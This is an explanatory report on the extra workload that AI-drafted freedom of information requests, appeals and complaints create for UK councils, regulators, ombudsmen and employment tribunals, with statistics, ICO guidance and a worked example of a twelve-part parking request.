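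Suppose a complaints team has 100 working hours a week and receives 50 complaints that take two hours each, so it just keeps up. Then ten of the 50 people start sending long AI-written letters that take six hours each. The work rises to 140 hours a week, and the team falls another 40 hours behind every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 400 hours, or four weeks' work. If the team answers letters in the order they arrive, a resident who then sends two sentences about a missed bin waits four weeks before anyone opens the email. The figures are invented, but any team already at its limit would fall behind in the same way. A team with 40 spare hours a week could handle the ten long letters without delaying anyone.

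Managers will usually protect work that has a legal time limit or is overseen by an ombudsman. To do so, they may move an officer from work that has neither, such as returning phone calls or checking on a repair. The complaints team may then meet its targets while another service falls behind, and nobody connects that delay with long letters.

MPs' offices and schools have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, which funds MPs' offices, limits what each MP can spend on staff, so a doubled caseload falls on the same few caseworkers. In schools, staff commonly account for around 80% of spending, according to Browne Jacobson, and 84% of the leaders it surveyed were reviewing how many staff they needed because of financial pressure. Few schools have a complaints officer, so when a 45-page letter arrives, the head or a deputy often reads it,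 which takes time they would otherwise spend on pupils.

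## How have AI-written requests changed freedom of information?

There are better statistics on freedom of information requests than on complaints to councils or schools, because the Cabinet Office has counted requests to central government since the Act took effect in 2005. Departments and the other central bodies it monitors received 94,526 requests in 2025, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). That was the highest annual total so far, and 14% more than the 83,041 received in 2024.

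The total includes the National Archives, which distorts it. Since 2021 the Ministry of Defence has been moving about 9.7 million service records there. The ministry treated applications for these files as routine business, but the archive logs them as FOI requests, so people researching relatives' war records may have been adding to the count. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) therefore uses the figures for government departments alone. Requests to departments rose by 21%, from 38,536 to 46,545, so ordinary requests probably grew faster than the overall total.

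The growth then slowed. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) put the total for January to March 2026 at 20,592 requests, 10% lower than a year earlier. The National Archives received 2,555 fewer requests, while all the other bodies together received 212 more, a rise of about 1.4%. Requests to departments rose 2%. The quarter did not repeat the jump of 2025, though a single quarter is not enough to show a trend.

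Transport for London received a record number of requests in 2025–26, but only about four more a week than in its previous busiest year. Scottish public bodies also reported a record 111,241 requests in 2025–26, up 13%, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026).

Nobody collects the figures for councils, hospitals and police forces in the rest of the UK. Larger authorities are supposed to publish their own, but Rosenbaum says many don't. Those that do report very different trends. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Freedom of Information/Environmental Information Regulations* page lists 858 completed requests in 2022 and 1,253 in 2025, but annual growth slowed from 20% to 14% and then 7% while chatbots were becoming more popular. Requests to Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, fell from 181 between April and June 2025 to 98 in the same months of 2026.

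### How many requests involve AI?

The best estimates come from Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College, who surveyed local government FOI officers in January 2025 and January 2026. In *Written Evidence submitted Ben Worthy, Birkbeck College, University of London (WRP 25)*, he reports that on average officers thought AI had assisted 5% of requests in the first survey and 11% in the second. He conservatively estimates that councils receive 200,000 requests a year, so 11% would be about 22,000. These percentages are officers' impressions, and "assisted" covers everything from corrected spelling to a request whose idea and wording both came from a chatbot. Officers told him that AI-assisted requests tended to be longer and took more time, though some said AI had made requests better because they got to the point.

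Warren Seddon, the ICO's director of FOI, told MPs in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that around 12% of people in an ICO poll of the public said they had made an FOI request because a generative AI tool prompted them while they were researching something. The Scottish Information Commissioner took this to mean that AI tools suggested about an eighth of recent requests. Some reports took it to mean that one in eight members of the public had made such a request, which is much less plausible because that would be more than six million people, far more than the known volume of requests allows.

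Chatbots can also increase demand by suggesting requests, which has little to do with how much effort a request takes to write. For example, a person asks a chatbot how much their council spent on a new cycle lane. The chatbot cannot find the figure online, so it mentions the right to request it and offers to draft the letter. The person may never have heard of the Freedom of Information Act.

Shetland Islands Council had blamed its growing FOI workload on political parties, government and the media. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports that in November the council's governance director, Kristen Johnson, told a meeting that AI-generated requests were becoming "more and more of an issue". Johnson added that the number of questions in each request was rising, whether or not AI had written it. A letter with twelve questions may still be counted as one request in the statistics.

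### Why appeals have grown faster than requests

Anyone unhappy with a response can ask the authority for an internal review and then complain to the ICO, or in Scotland appeal to the Scottish Information Commissioner. Both services are free, and demand for both has grown much faster than the number of requests. The ICO received 7,639 FOI complaints in 2024–25 and 10,713 in 2025–26, a rise of 40%. Complaints were up 16% on a year earlier in the first quarter and 60% by the third. Seddon told the committee that complaints had historically risen by 20% to 25% every five years.

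In Scotland, appeals rose by 83%, from 593 to 1,084. Two people sent 120 of these appeals in two months, and there was evidence that AI had generated all of them, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026). Without them, appeals would have risen by 63%, still nearly five times the growth in requests. The Commissioner closed those 120 cases before investigation and has since given himself the power to limit how many of one person's appeals his staff investigate at a time.

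Seddon thinks AI is probably driving the increase, mainly by giving people the confidence to continue. Someone who might once have given up after a refusal full of section numbers can now paste it into a chatbot and get a two-page legalistic reply. He said he had no evidence that proved this, but Eirian Walsh Atkins, the Cabinet Office's deputy director for FOI, gave the same committee a similar account. She said people were using AI in the more complex stages of the process, complaints and litigation, but she did not think it played a significant part in first requests to the Cabinet Office.

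This matters for the workload because an appeal takes far more work than a request, and all appeals go to the ICO, while requests are spread over tens of thousands of public authorities. By May 2026 the ICO's open caseload had grown from just under 1,500 to nearly 4,000, and a non-priority complaint waited eight months for a case officer. Seddon expected the wait to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year, with a budget slightly down in cash terms.

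Many of the people who complain are right. The ICO upholds about 55% of complaints wholly or partly, and 77% of the Scottish Commissioner's decisions in 2025–26 went at least partly in the requester's favour. The Scottish percentage leaves out cases that never reached a decision, including the 120, so it is weak evidence of whether mass-produced appeals are justified. A long queue also helps authorities that want to withhold information. *Improving FOI and Parliamentary Questions* (mySociety, 2026) points out that these authorities know the ICO will take a long time to overrule them.

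### What the law lets staff do

The ICO guidance of 6 May 2026 says FOI officers cannot set aside a request because a chatbot has obviously written it. The guidance explained how four sections of the Act apply to AI-written requests, but did not change the law.

Under section 8 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a valid request must be in writing, give the requester's name and an address for correspondence, which can be an email address, and describe the information wanted. These requirements do not depend on who wrote the text. The ICO compares AI with social media, which people can generally use to make valid requests even though Parliament did not have it in mind in 2000. AI could still cause a problem under section 8 if somebody uses it to send requests under false names, or if a bot sends them without human involvement.

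Staff may politely tell the requester about a misquoted law or an invented ICO decision, and the ICO suggests showing its guidance to anyone who objects. But such mistakes do not excuse staff from answering the request. In the week to 4 December 2026, Miller reported that the ICO had taken enforcement action against a council that neglected its FOI backlog, and that another public body had received a reprimand for "suspending" a requester's FOI rights.

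Section 16 requires the authority to give reasonable advice and assistance. If it cannot tell what somebody wants, it should promptly ask, and the 20-working-day time limit restarts when they reply. Central government bodies gave this sort of help with 2,010 requests in the first quarter of 2026, about one in ten. It is hard to tell from a single figure whether AI has made clarification more common. Scotland should soon have better evidence, because its Commissioner has asked public bodies to report their clarification requests every quarter, starting with July to September 2026.

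Section 12 contains the cost limit, which is £600 for central government and £450 for other public bodies. Regulations made in 2004 value staff time at £25 an hour, whatever the person earns. Seddon told MPs in May that neither the limits nor the hourly rate had changed. A government department therefore has to spend up to 24 hours on a request, and a council up to 18.

These hours include only the time spent establishing whether the authority holds the information, then finding, retrieving and extracting it. They exclude time spent working out what a confusing letter means or deciding whether an exemption applies. Section 12 therefore protects authorities well against requests for too much information, but gives them almost no protection against wordy requests for a little. Officials have discussed lowering the limit, but that would not change which work counts towards it. Australia's government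 went further and proposed fees.

Section 14 covers vexatious and repeated requests. An authority need not answer a request substantially similar to one it has already answered for the same person, unless a reasonable time has passed. "Vexatious" is harder to define. Tribunals and courts consider the burden on the authority, the requester's motive, the value of the request and any harassment of staff. The label applies to the request, not the requester. The ICO's examples involving AI include requests intended only to disrupt an authority's work, persistent letters about a matter the authority has told the requester is closed, and group campaigns that send many related requests. Section 14 can also apply to a single request if it would be excessively burdensome in ways that the cost limit does not cover.

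Authorities use section 12 far more often than section 14. In the first quarter of 2026, central government bodies refused 2,196 requests on cost under section 12, and 158 as vexatious and 50 as repeated under section 14. If AI had produced many abusive requests to central government, one might expect more refusals under section 14, though officers may also avoid using it because calling a request vexatious invites an appeal.

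### A twelve-part request, step by step

Suppose a driver receives a parking penalty in Mill Street, where a tree hid the sign. She asks a chatbot for help, and it drafts a six-page FOI request to the council, with twelve numbered parts. The street, the letter and the times below are invented.

| Part | What the letter asks for | What the council does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Penalties issued in Mill Street since 2023, and how many the council cancelled | Searches its database (one hour) |
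| 3–4 | The council's total parking income and how it spent the money | Sends a link to the published figures |
| 5–6 | All emails "relating to the matter", and all staff messages about Mill Street | Asks what she means, then estimates the search |
| 7 | Inspection records for the sign | Finds the file (one hour) |
| 8 | Training material for parking wardens | Sends the manual |
| 9 | Why the council thinks the sign is lawful | Checks for an existing document but need not write a new explanation |
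| 10 | The names of the wardens | Considers the exemption for personal information |
| 11 | Photographs and notes about her own penalty | Handles this under data protection law |
| 12 | Cancellation of the penalty | Refers her to the parking appeals process |

The officer first checks the letter against section 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. It contains valid requests, because the driver has given her name and email address and most of the letter describes the information she wants. The chatbot has wrongly given the deadline as ten days and cited an ICO decision that does not exist. The officer corrects both errors in two polite sentences and continues handling the requests.

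Part 5 is unclear because "the matter" could be the sign, her penalty or parking enforcement in general, so the officer asks which she means. The time limit for that part restarts when she replies, but the clear questions keep their original deadline. She could paste the officer's email into the chatbot and send back another three pages. The ICO says FOI teams already receive long, complex replies like this. In this example, she answers briefly that she wants everything about Mill Street.

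The officer can now estimate the cost. The parking team finds 1,200 emails and messages that mention the street. Checking them at one minute each would take 20 hours and cost £500, which is over the council's £450 limit. Separate questions in one letter generally count as separate requests, but a council may combine the costs of those that seek the same or similar information. Parts 1, 2 and 7 also concern enforcement in Mill Street and need another two hours. The total is 22 hours, or £550, so the council can refuse all five parts. A government department would have to answer if it faced the same search, because its limit is £600.

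Under section 16, the refusal should come with advice. The officer might suggest limiting the search to the past year's emails about the sign. If there are 240 of these, the search takes four hours, and the total falls to six hours, or £150. The driver then gets the emails most likely to help her, along with the numbers and the inspection records.

Section 14 would be a poor choice here. The letter is clumsy, but the driver has a serious purpose and has written only once. The council would have a stronger case if she sent twelve new questions a week about the same penalty after it had told her the matter was closed.

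The officer may have spent three hours reading the letter, correcting it, asking for clarification and explaining the refusal, and none of that time counted towards the limit. If the driver had sent only the first two questions, in two lines, the officer might have handled the whole request in a little over an hour.

The example also depends on what the council has already published. Parts 3 and 4 need only a link because the local government transparency code requires councils to publish their parking income. The government is consulting on abolishing the code, arguing that there is limited evidence that it strengthens accountability. Miller thinks abolishing it would generate more requests, since people already often request the information it covers.

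### Advice to people who use a chatbot

The ICO has also added advice on AI to its guidance for the public. According to mySociety's *New ICO guidance*, the ICO advises people to check that the chatbot has not widened their request, keep the wording clear and concise, verify the facts and the choice of authority, and read the letter for tone. An inaccurate or complicated request makes it harder for the ICO to help if the person later complains. Cheshire East Council has put some of the ICO's wording on its own FOI page, according to Miller.

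The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* recommends writing a draft first and asking the chatbot to improve it, because a request that starts with the chatbot is more likely to drift from what the person wanted. It says people can also ask the chatbot to simplify its text. It advises people who ask for a review to explain why they are unhappy instead of copying a chatbot's reasons. It also warns that the Commissioner may refuse to investigate frivolous or vexatious appeals, and that largely machine-generated appeals are more likely to fall into that category.

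This advice is sensible, but the people who most need it may never see it. Someone who has just learned about FOI from a chatbot has no particular reason to visit a regulator's website before sending a request. Rosenbaum similarly argues that a well-written prompt can produce a short, precise request, but that people who make requests only because AI has shown them how probably don't know how to write such a prompt.

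mySociety is a charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people make FOI requests in public. It was founded on the principle that digital tools should make it easier to deal with government, so it welcomes the lower barrier. It also accepts that the sudden increase in correspondence has burdened authorities, while noting that the jury is still out on whether AI is the direct cause.

mySociety's preferred answer is to make each response useful to more people. On WhatDoTheyKnow the reply to one person's question is public, so the next person can find it without asking. mySociety calls this turning a private benefit into a collective one. The argument is convincing for questions that many people share, such as a council's spending on agency staff. It is much less convincing for a question about one parking sign, and mySociety concedes that publishing replies does not solve the problem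 of complaints to the regulators. For those it proposes more money, which it calls a "boring" solution.

### Requests for one's own data

Part 11 of the driver's letter asks for information about her, so it is a subject access request under data protection law. Unlike an FOI request, a subject access request can go to any organisation that holds the person's data, including a private employer, bank or landlord, and the reply goes only to that person.

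Data protection law also has no equivalent of the £450 or £600 ceiling, but the organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. It can extend the one-month deadline for a complex request, and it can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The law firm Slaughter and May says lawyers typically consider this test slightly harder to meet than "vexatious", so an employer should be careful about applying the FOI rules to data protection requests.

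Employers report the same trouble with subject access requests as public bodies do with FOI requests, because chatbots change both in the same way. An employee in a dispute with a manager can ask for every email that mentions them, and a chatbot may add demands for metadata, overseas laws and a separate complaint. The employer then has to search the mailboxes and remove other people's personal details. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the same approach as its FOI guidance. A request is valid if it is clear that the person wants their own information, however badly the chatbot has worded it.

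However, mistakes here can do more damage than an invented court case, which wastes an officer's time. If a chatbot invents a contact address, an organisation could send somebody's medical or employment records to a stranger, so the ICO tells organisations to check the address against their own records. It also warns that fraudsters may use AI to forge identity documents or letters of authority to get another person's data.

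Data protection complaints to the ICO rose from around 42,300 in 2024–25 to 76,700 in 2025–26, according to Local Government Lawyer. This 81% increase is about twice the growth in FOI complaints. The total covers every kind of data protection complaint, so it can't be used to work out how many began with an access request, or how many of those requests a chatbot wrote.

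## Are ombudsmen receiving more complaints because of AI?

Most UK ombudsmen had more work in 2025–26 than in the year before, and several suspect that AI is one reason. The most quoted figures concern the Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords in England. A TechCrunch article, which the Ukrainian site Internetua translated, reported that complaints to this ombudsman had more than doubled since ChatGPT appeared, from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. But these figures seem to count the ombudsman's decisions, not the complaints it received.

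### What the housing figures count

The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* lists 7,082 "determinations" (decisions the ombudsman makes after investigating a complaint) for the year to March 2025. This matches the quoted "just over 7,000".

Far more people contact the Housing Ombudsman than get a decision. Its *Landlord complaint statistics* show 11,205 complaints and enquiries in January to March 2023. The ombudsman made 1,284 decisions in the next quarter and reported this as a 69% increase, which implies only about 760 decisions in January to March. The figure of 2,600 is therefore much too low for a year's complaints but plausible for a year's decisions.

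Official sources give different starting figures. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) puts the Housing Ombudsman's decisions in 2022–23 at 5,000, which would make the rise 42% instead of about 170%. The quarterly figures fit the lower starting figure better. At 760 a quarter, the ombudsman would have made about 3,000 decisions in a year, and it made 5,460 in 2023–24.

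The number of decisions depends on staff as well as demand. An ombudsman with a backlog can make more decisions by hiring caseworkers, even if complaints don't increase. Social landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman through a fee per home, which was due to rise from £8.03 to £10.56 in April 2026, according to Property118's *Housing Ombudsman sets targets to tackle social housing complaints*. If the extra money pays for more caseworkers, decisions will probably rise again, regardless of how tenants use chatbots.

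### Other reasons for the rise in housing complaints

Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman almost certainly rose, but ChatGPT arrived at the same time as a national scandal about mould. In November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot, a coroner found that prolonged exposure to mould in a Rochdale flat had caused the death of two-year-old Awaab Ishak. The ombudsman received 11,205 complaints and enquiries in early 2023, 38% more than in the previous quarter. Few tenants were probably using a chatbot to write to their landlord by then, so publicity and winter damp are more likely explanations.

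Landlords' duties also grew stricter in April 2024, when the Housing Ombudsman's Complaint Handling Code became statutory. Among other things, landlords have to tell residents about the ombudsman. A landlord that used to ignore letters now has to give a final answer, after which the tenant can go to the ombudsman. Better complaint handling can therefore increase the ombudsman's workload, at least for a few years.

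Many of the homes were also in poor condition. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) reported that complaints about substandard living conditions rose by 474% between 2019–20 and 2024–25. It blamed landlords' repeated failures on problems including missing property records, temporary fixes and poor diagnosis. That period began three years before ChatGPT was released, but figures for only two years don't show when most of the growth happened.

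Awaab's Law, which requires social landlords to deal with dangerous damp and mould within set times, came too late to explain the 7,082 decisions. It took effect in October 2025, six months after the year covered by those decisions ended (Property118, *Social housing landlords fail to tackle repairs ahead of Awaab’s law*, 2025). The law may well add to later totals. Smith (2026) reports in *Awaab's Law insight report* that landlords could not show they had met the requirements in 78% of the first cases. Tenants had taken all of these cases to the ombudsman, so this figure probably overstates how often landlords break the law.

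### Are landlords settling more cases early?

The Housing Ombudsman made 8,783 decisions in 2025–26, 24% more than the year before. Preddy (2026), in *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues*, reports that the uphold rate fell from 71% to 62%. Part of the fall is because the ombudsman now examines how the landlord handled the formal complaint in every full investigation, even if the resident did not raise it. Without this change, the rate would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

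The smaller share of complaints upheld does not necessarily mean that chatbots were bringing in weaker ones, because the largest increase was in findings of "reasonable redress", which rose from 13% to 20%. In these cases the landlord had done something wrong but had already made up for it adequately, so the tenant had a real grievance even though the ombudsman did not uphold the complaint. Findings of no maladministration, meaning that the landlord had not acted wrongly, rose less, from 13% to 17%.

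Housing associations settle more cases this way than councils do. Reasonable redress made up 31% of their results, compared with 12% for councils, which may have less freedom to offer compensation early. The ombudsman therefore upheld 72% of complaints about councils and 59% of those about housing associations.

Even if AI did lower the uphold rate, more people with justified complaints might be getting help. Suppose an ombudsman upholds 68 out of 100 complaints. If people use chatbots to make 20 more, and half of those are justified, the ombudsman upholds 78 out of 120. The rate falls to 65%, but ten more people have their complaints upheld.

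### Complaints about councils

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman publishes the number of complaints it receives, so its figures are a better measure of demand. It received 27,625 in 2025–26, according to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. That was a 33% increase, after a 16% increase the year before. Complaints about benefits and tax grew fastest, by 65%, followed by housing at 46% and children's services at 41%.

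The Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, did not mention AI when she announced these figures. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), she attributed the rise to a widening gap between what people expect from public services and what they get. She said complaints had risen in every service area. This is consistent with her explanation, but also with AI use, since a chatbot can help someone complain about any service. Councils were already short of money in 2024–25, so Clarke's explanation does not by itself account for the growth doubling in a single year.

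The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales reported 4,183 complaints about public services in 2025–26, up 29%. Its announcement attributed the rise to pressure on those services and did not mention AI. However, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing of December 2025 lists the Welsh and Scottish offices among those that had noticed more use of AI in complaints.

Complaints about lawyers have also increased, which pressure on public services cannot explain. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about legal services in England and Wales, received more than 14,000 in 2025–26, up 37%, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*. AI could be causing both increases, but people may also have become more willing to complain for other reasons.

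*Introducing the new virtual assistant* describes the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's new AI chatbot, which explains how to complain and which matters the ombudsman can consider. The chatbot could prevent some misdirected complaints, but only from people who visit the ombudsman's website before they complain.

### Complaints about the NHS and government departments

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about the NHS in England and about UK government departments, has linked AI to its workload more directly. People have to send complaints about departments through their MP, so an MP's caseworker spends time on an AI-written complaint before it reaches the ombudsman.

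According to a PHSO memorandum cited by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, 64% more complaints were passed to investigation in 2025–26 than in 2022–23. The office's earlier briefing gave a figure of 9,692 for 2024–25, up 25% since 2022–23. If both documents count the same thing, the total for 2025–26 was about 12,700, almost a third more than a year earlier. At the end of March 2026, 3,428 cases were waiting for a caseworker, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

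The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026) includes evidence that the head of the office, Paula Sussex, and its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, gave to MPs that month. Sussex said her staff could see in their casework that AI tools were driving demand. Hilsenrath said that when a caseworker does not uphold a complaint, a 20-page challenge may arrive half an hour later, often citing irrelevant legislation. Hardly anyone could write 20 legalistic pages in half an hour unaided, so the timing is good evidence of AI use.

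Sussex said staff still had to go through these challenges as they would any other letter, and the office was hiring more legal staff to deal with them. Hilsenrath said the office had upheld only 8% of appeals against its decisions in the past year, though she did not say how many of them involved AI.

The evidence that AI brings in new complaints is weaker. Sussex named AI as one hypothesis, along with the quality of public services and people's trust in them, but said she would rather wait for the research her office had commissioned. Hilsenrath also said it was good that AI helps people complain.

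The PHSO suggests AI prompts for complainants to use. It at first withheld a full explanation of how it chooses cases, partly because it knew that complainants were using AI and it wanted a fair result, but it decided to publish one in April 2026. Mid Cheshire Hospitals, an NHS trust, has adapted the ombudsman's advice for its own complaints page. The trust asks people to describe in simple language what happened and how it affected them, and warns that it may ask them to resubmit a complaint that AI has made too complicated.

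### Why complaints about banks fell

AI does not seem to always increase the number of complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 47,300 complaints between October and December 2025, its lowest level in two years (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). It had received 68,400 in the same months of 2024.

FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years* describes two changes that had little to do with AI: the regulator had paused the handling of complaints about commission on car loans, and the ombudsman had begun to charge professional representatives for bringing cases. Complaints about hire purchase for vehicles fell from 76,200 to 37,700 over the full year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Complaints about car and motorcycle insurance, which the changes probably affected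 little, also fell, from 14,100 to 13,400.

AI may still have had some effect, even though the total was falling. More people were contacting the service directly instead of through a representative, and these are the people a chatbot is most likely to help.

In its response to a review of AI in financial services, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. An initial assessment is an investigator's first view of who is right, and either side can reject it and ask for an ombudsman's final decision.

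The estimate comes from a small sample that does not cover complaints as they first arrive. The share among new complaints may well be lower, because people who have just heard that they are likely to lose have more reason to write a long rebuttal. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Lipson describes the sample only as "recent complaints", which makes the finding sound broader than it was.

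The service said heavy use of AI had made some parties more entrenched and affected how many cases reached the final stage. This resembles the PHSO's 20-page challenges and the growth in freedom of information appeals.

Some of the worst examples have come from professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of a customer's compensation. Some have replied to provisional decisions of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200 pages that contained multiple errors. The service tells consumers that inaccurate or irrelevant material can delay their case, and that it would like to hear about their experience in their own words. It also accepts that AI can help people who are vulnerable or struggle to express themselves in writing.

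The Property Ombudsman is a redress scheme for property agents, such as estate and letting agents, and not a public body. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to the scheme were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. That averages about 22% a year, which is slower than the latest annual rise in complaints about councils. The scheme cites greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform as well as AI. It says AI-assisted complaints can look persuasive while missing important facts.

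### Why high uphold rates are weak evidence

Ombudsmen often cite high uphold rates as evidence that the extra complaints are serious, as the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) does in its briefing. Most of these rates leave out complaints that staff reject at an earlier stage. The table's figures come from Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*, the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *2025-26 Complaints statistics* and, for the PHSO, a letter from a campaign group critical of it, in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from PHSOtheFACTS on the PHSO's oral evidence session* (2026).

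| Ombudsman | Cases investigated in detail | Share of all cases decided | Upheld, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | 4,335 | 20% | 86% |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | 722 | under 2% | about 60% |
| Scottish Public Services Ombudsman | 163 | 3% | 81% |

The uphold rates in the last column would not change if chatbots produced a thousand hopeless complaints and staff rejected them all at the first stage. The rates can even rise when an overloaded office becomes more selective. In November 2025 the PHSO raised the score a complaint needs to be investigated, so its later uphold rates will cover a different mix of cases. In Scotland, the rate fell from 86% to 81%, but with 163 investigations a drop of that size is about eight cases.

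Comparisons between ombudsmen are also unreliable. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's rate includes some cases where the council had already put things right, whereas the Housing Ombudsman counts such cases separately as "reasonable redress". The gap between 86% and 62% therefore does not show that councils are worse than landlords.

The share of complaints that staff reject early would be a better test of whether AI is leading people to make groundless ones. For councils, that share seems to have barely changed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* gives 4,441 detailed investigations out of 22,010 complaints and enquiries, also about 20%, although those figures have a somewhat wider scope. But in 2025–26 the office received about 5,600 more complaints than it decided, and if many of the undecided ones turn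 out to be groundless, the share it investigates will fall.

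## What is happening in courts and tribunals?

Employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers, have the best-documented backlog of any body in the debate about AI-written complaints. A tribunal has to hear a valid claim unless the worker withdraws it, the two sides settle or a judge strikes it out, whereas an ombudsman can turn away most complaints after a short assessment.

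The Ministry of Justice counts "single" claims, which one person brings against an employer, separately from "multiple" claims, in which a group of workers sue the same employer. The table combines figures for single claims from the September 2026 issue of the ministry's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* with full-year figures for single claims from the June 2026 issue. The percentages are changes from the same period a year earlier.

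| Single claims | Year to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 50,000 (up 39%) | 14,000 (up 28%) |
| Closed | 26,000 (down 12%) | 6,100 (down 6%) |
| Open at the end | 64,000 (up 55%) | 70,000 (up 51%) |

The 39% rise that Freedman cites from The Economist and the 28% rise in The Guardian's story are therefore both correct. The first compares two full years, and the second compares a later quarter with the same quarter of 2025. By that quarter of 2025, claims had already risen to about 11,000 a quarter, from an average of 9,000 in 2024–25, so the 28% rise starts from a higher base. New claims also fell slightly, from 15,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 14,000 in the second.

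Freedman describes the 39% as a rise in people filing complaints against employers, but the figure covers only single claims. Multiple claims fell by 40%, to 44,000, so the total number of claims went down. Multiple claims swing widely because one equal pay dispute at a large council can bring in thousands of workers, so single claims are a better guide to what individuals with chatbots are doing.

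### Hearings in 2029 and 2030

Freedman also says that tribunals are now setting hearing dates in 2029, which is true of the slowest ones. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025), in October 2025 the London South tribunal in Croydon was giving dates in early 2029 for hearings of more than ten days. It could hold a one- or two-day hearing in the first half of 2027, and most other regions could do so by the middle of 2026.

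Waits at London South then grew longer. In October 2025 a five-day hearing there would have been listed for late 2027, but by March 2026 the likely date was 2029, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026). A relatively simple three-day case was listed for January 2030, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘National disgrace’: workers taking bosses to court forced to wait until 2030* (2026).

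Employment tribunal cases that ended in April 2026 had taken an average of 59.6 weeks, nearly three months more than a year earlier, according to the insurer ARAG in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*. That average includes cases that settled early, so it understates the wait for a full hearing. If tribunals kept closing cases at the April to June rate, they would need almost three years to clear the 70,000 open cases, even if nobody filed another claim.

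### Judges, new rights and the job market

The Economist blamed the 55% rise in the backlog "in large part" on "AI-fuelled claims", in a leader extracted by The Living Library. The official figures make this doubtful. Tribunals received about 36,000 single claims in 2024–25 and closed about 29,500, so the backlog would have grown by about 6,500 the following year if those numbers had stayed the same. It actually grew by about 24,000. Of the additional 17,500, extra claims account for 14,000 and fewer closures for 3,500.

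AI would have to account for 12,000 of the 14,000 extra claims to have caused even half of the growth through new claims alone. It could also have slowed closures by making cases longer. The ministry doesn't record whether claimants use AI. Judge Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said in March 2026 that the rise in claims had no obvious explanation, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

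The shortage of judges is easier to document. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported research by the Work Rights Centre, a legal advice charity, showing that England and Wales had 308 employment judges, nearly a fifth fewer than in 2022. The latest recruitment round filled 25.5 of 36 full-time posts. didlaw says the whole shortfall was in London, which also has the longest waits. Each administrative staff member was handling nearly twice as many cases as in 2022.

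The government has funded 34,590 sitting days for 2026–27, which the Bureau describes as a cut of 1,000 from two years earlier. But Parallel Parliament's *Employment Tribunals Service* (2025) reports that the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the courts, announced 33,900 for 2025–26, so the new allocation looks like a small increase on the previous year if both figures count the same thing. The allocation is a maximum, and tribunals usually sit for fewer days. Ministers cite a "virtual region" of remote hearings, which provides about 2,000 sitting days a year, according to Westminster Brief's *Employment Tribunals* (2026).

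The Work Rights Centre argues that long-term underinvestment caused the crisis, not an unusual number of claims. Solicitor News reports that the backlog grew more than three times as fast as sitting days in the two years to March 2025. This is good evidence that the tribunals were already in trouble, but the period ends just before claims jumped by 39%.

Two changes to employment law come too late to explain the rise in claims before July 2026. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will let workers claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, but only from January 2027 (Harrison, *The low down*). The time limit for most claims was due to go from three months to six in October 2026 (Real Employment Law Advice, *How long will it take to reach a final hearing*, 2026). *Employment Tribunals Under Strain*, by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, suggests that publicity about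 the Act may have made workers more aware of rights they already had.

The Act will have a greater effect on the number of claims from 2027. The government expects nearly 7,000 extra cases a year, and the Employment Lawyers Association thinks claims could rise by as much as a third. If claims do rise, it will be even harder to tell how much chatbots contributed to the increase.

A weak job market could also increase claims, because more people lose their jobs and finding another takes longer. Claims were higher during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic than they are now. But mass redundancies usually lead to many short disputes about notice and pay, and Clarke described the claims in the recent rise as more complex than the shorter ones of 2020. The mix of claims therefore gives little support to the idea that layoffs are the main cause, though they could be a partial one.

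Most workers must notify Acas, the state conciliation service, before they can file a tribunal claim. Acas had received 71,000 notifications by the end of September 2025, 26% more than a year earlier. The rise in claims is therefore at least partly real, although the tribunals' new case management system had caused some double counting.

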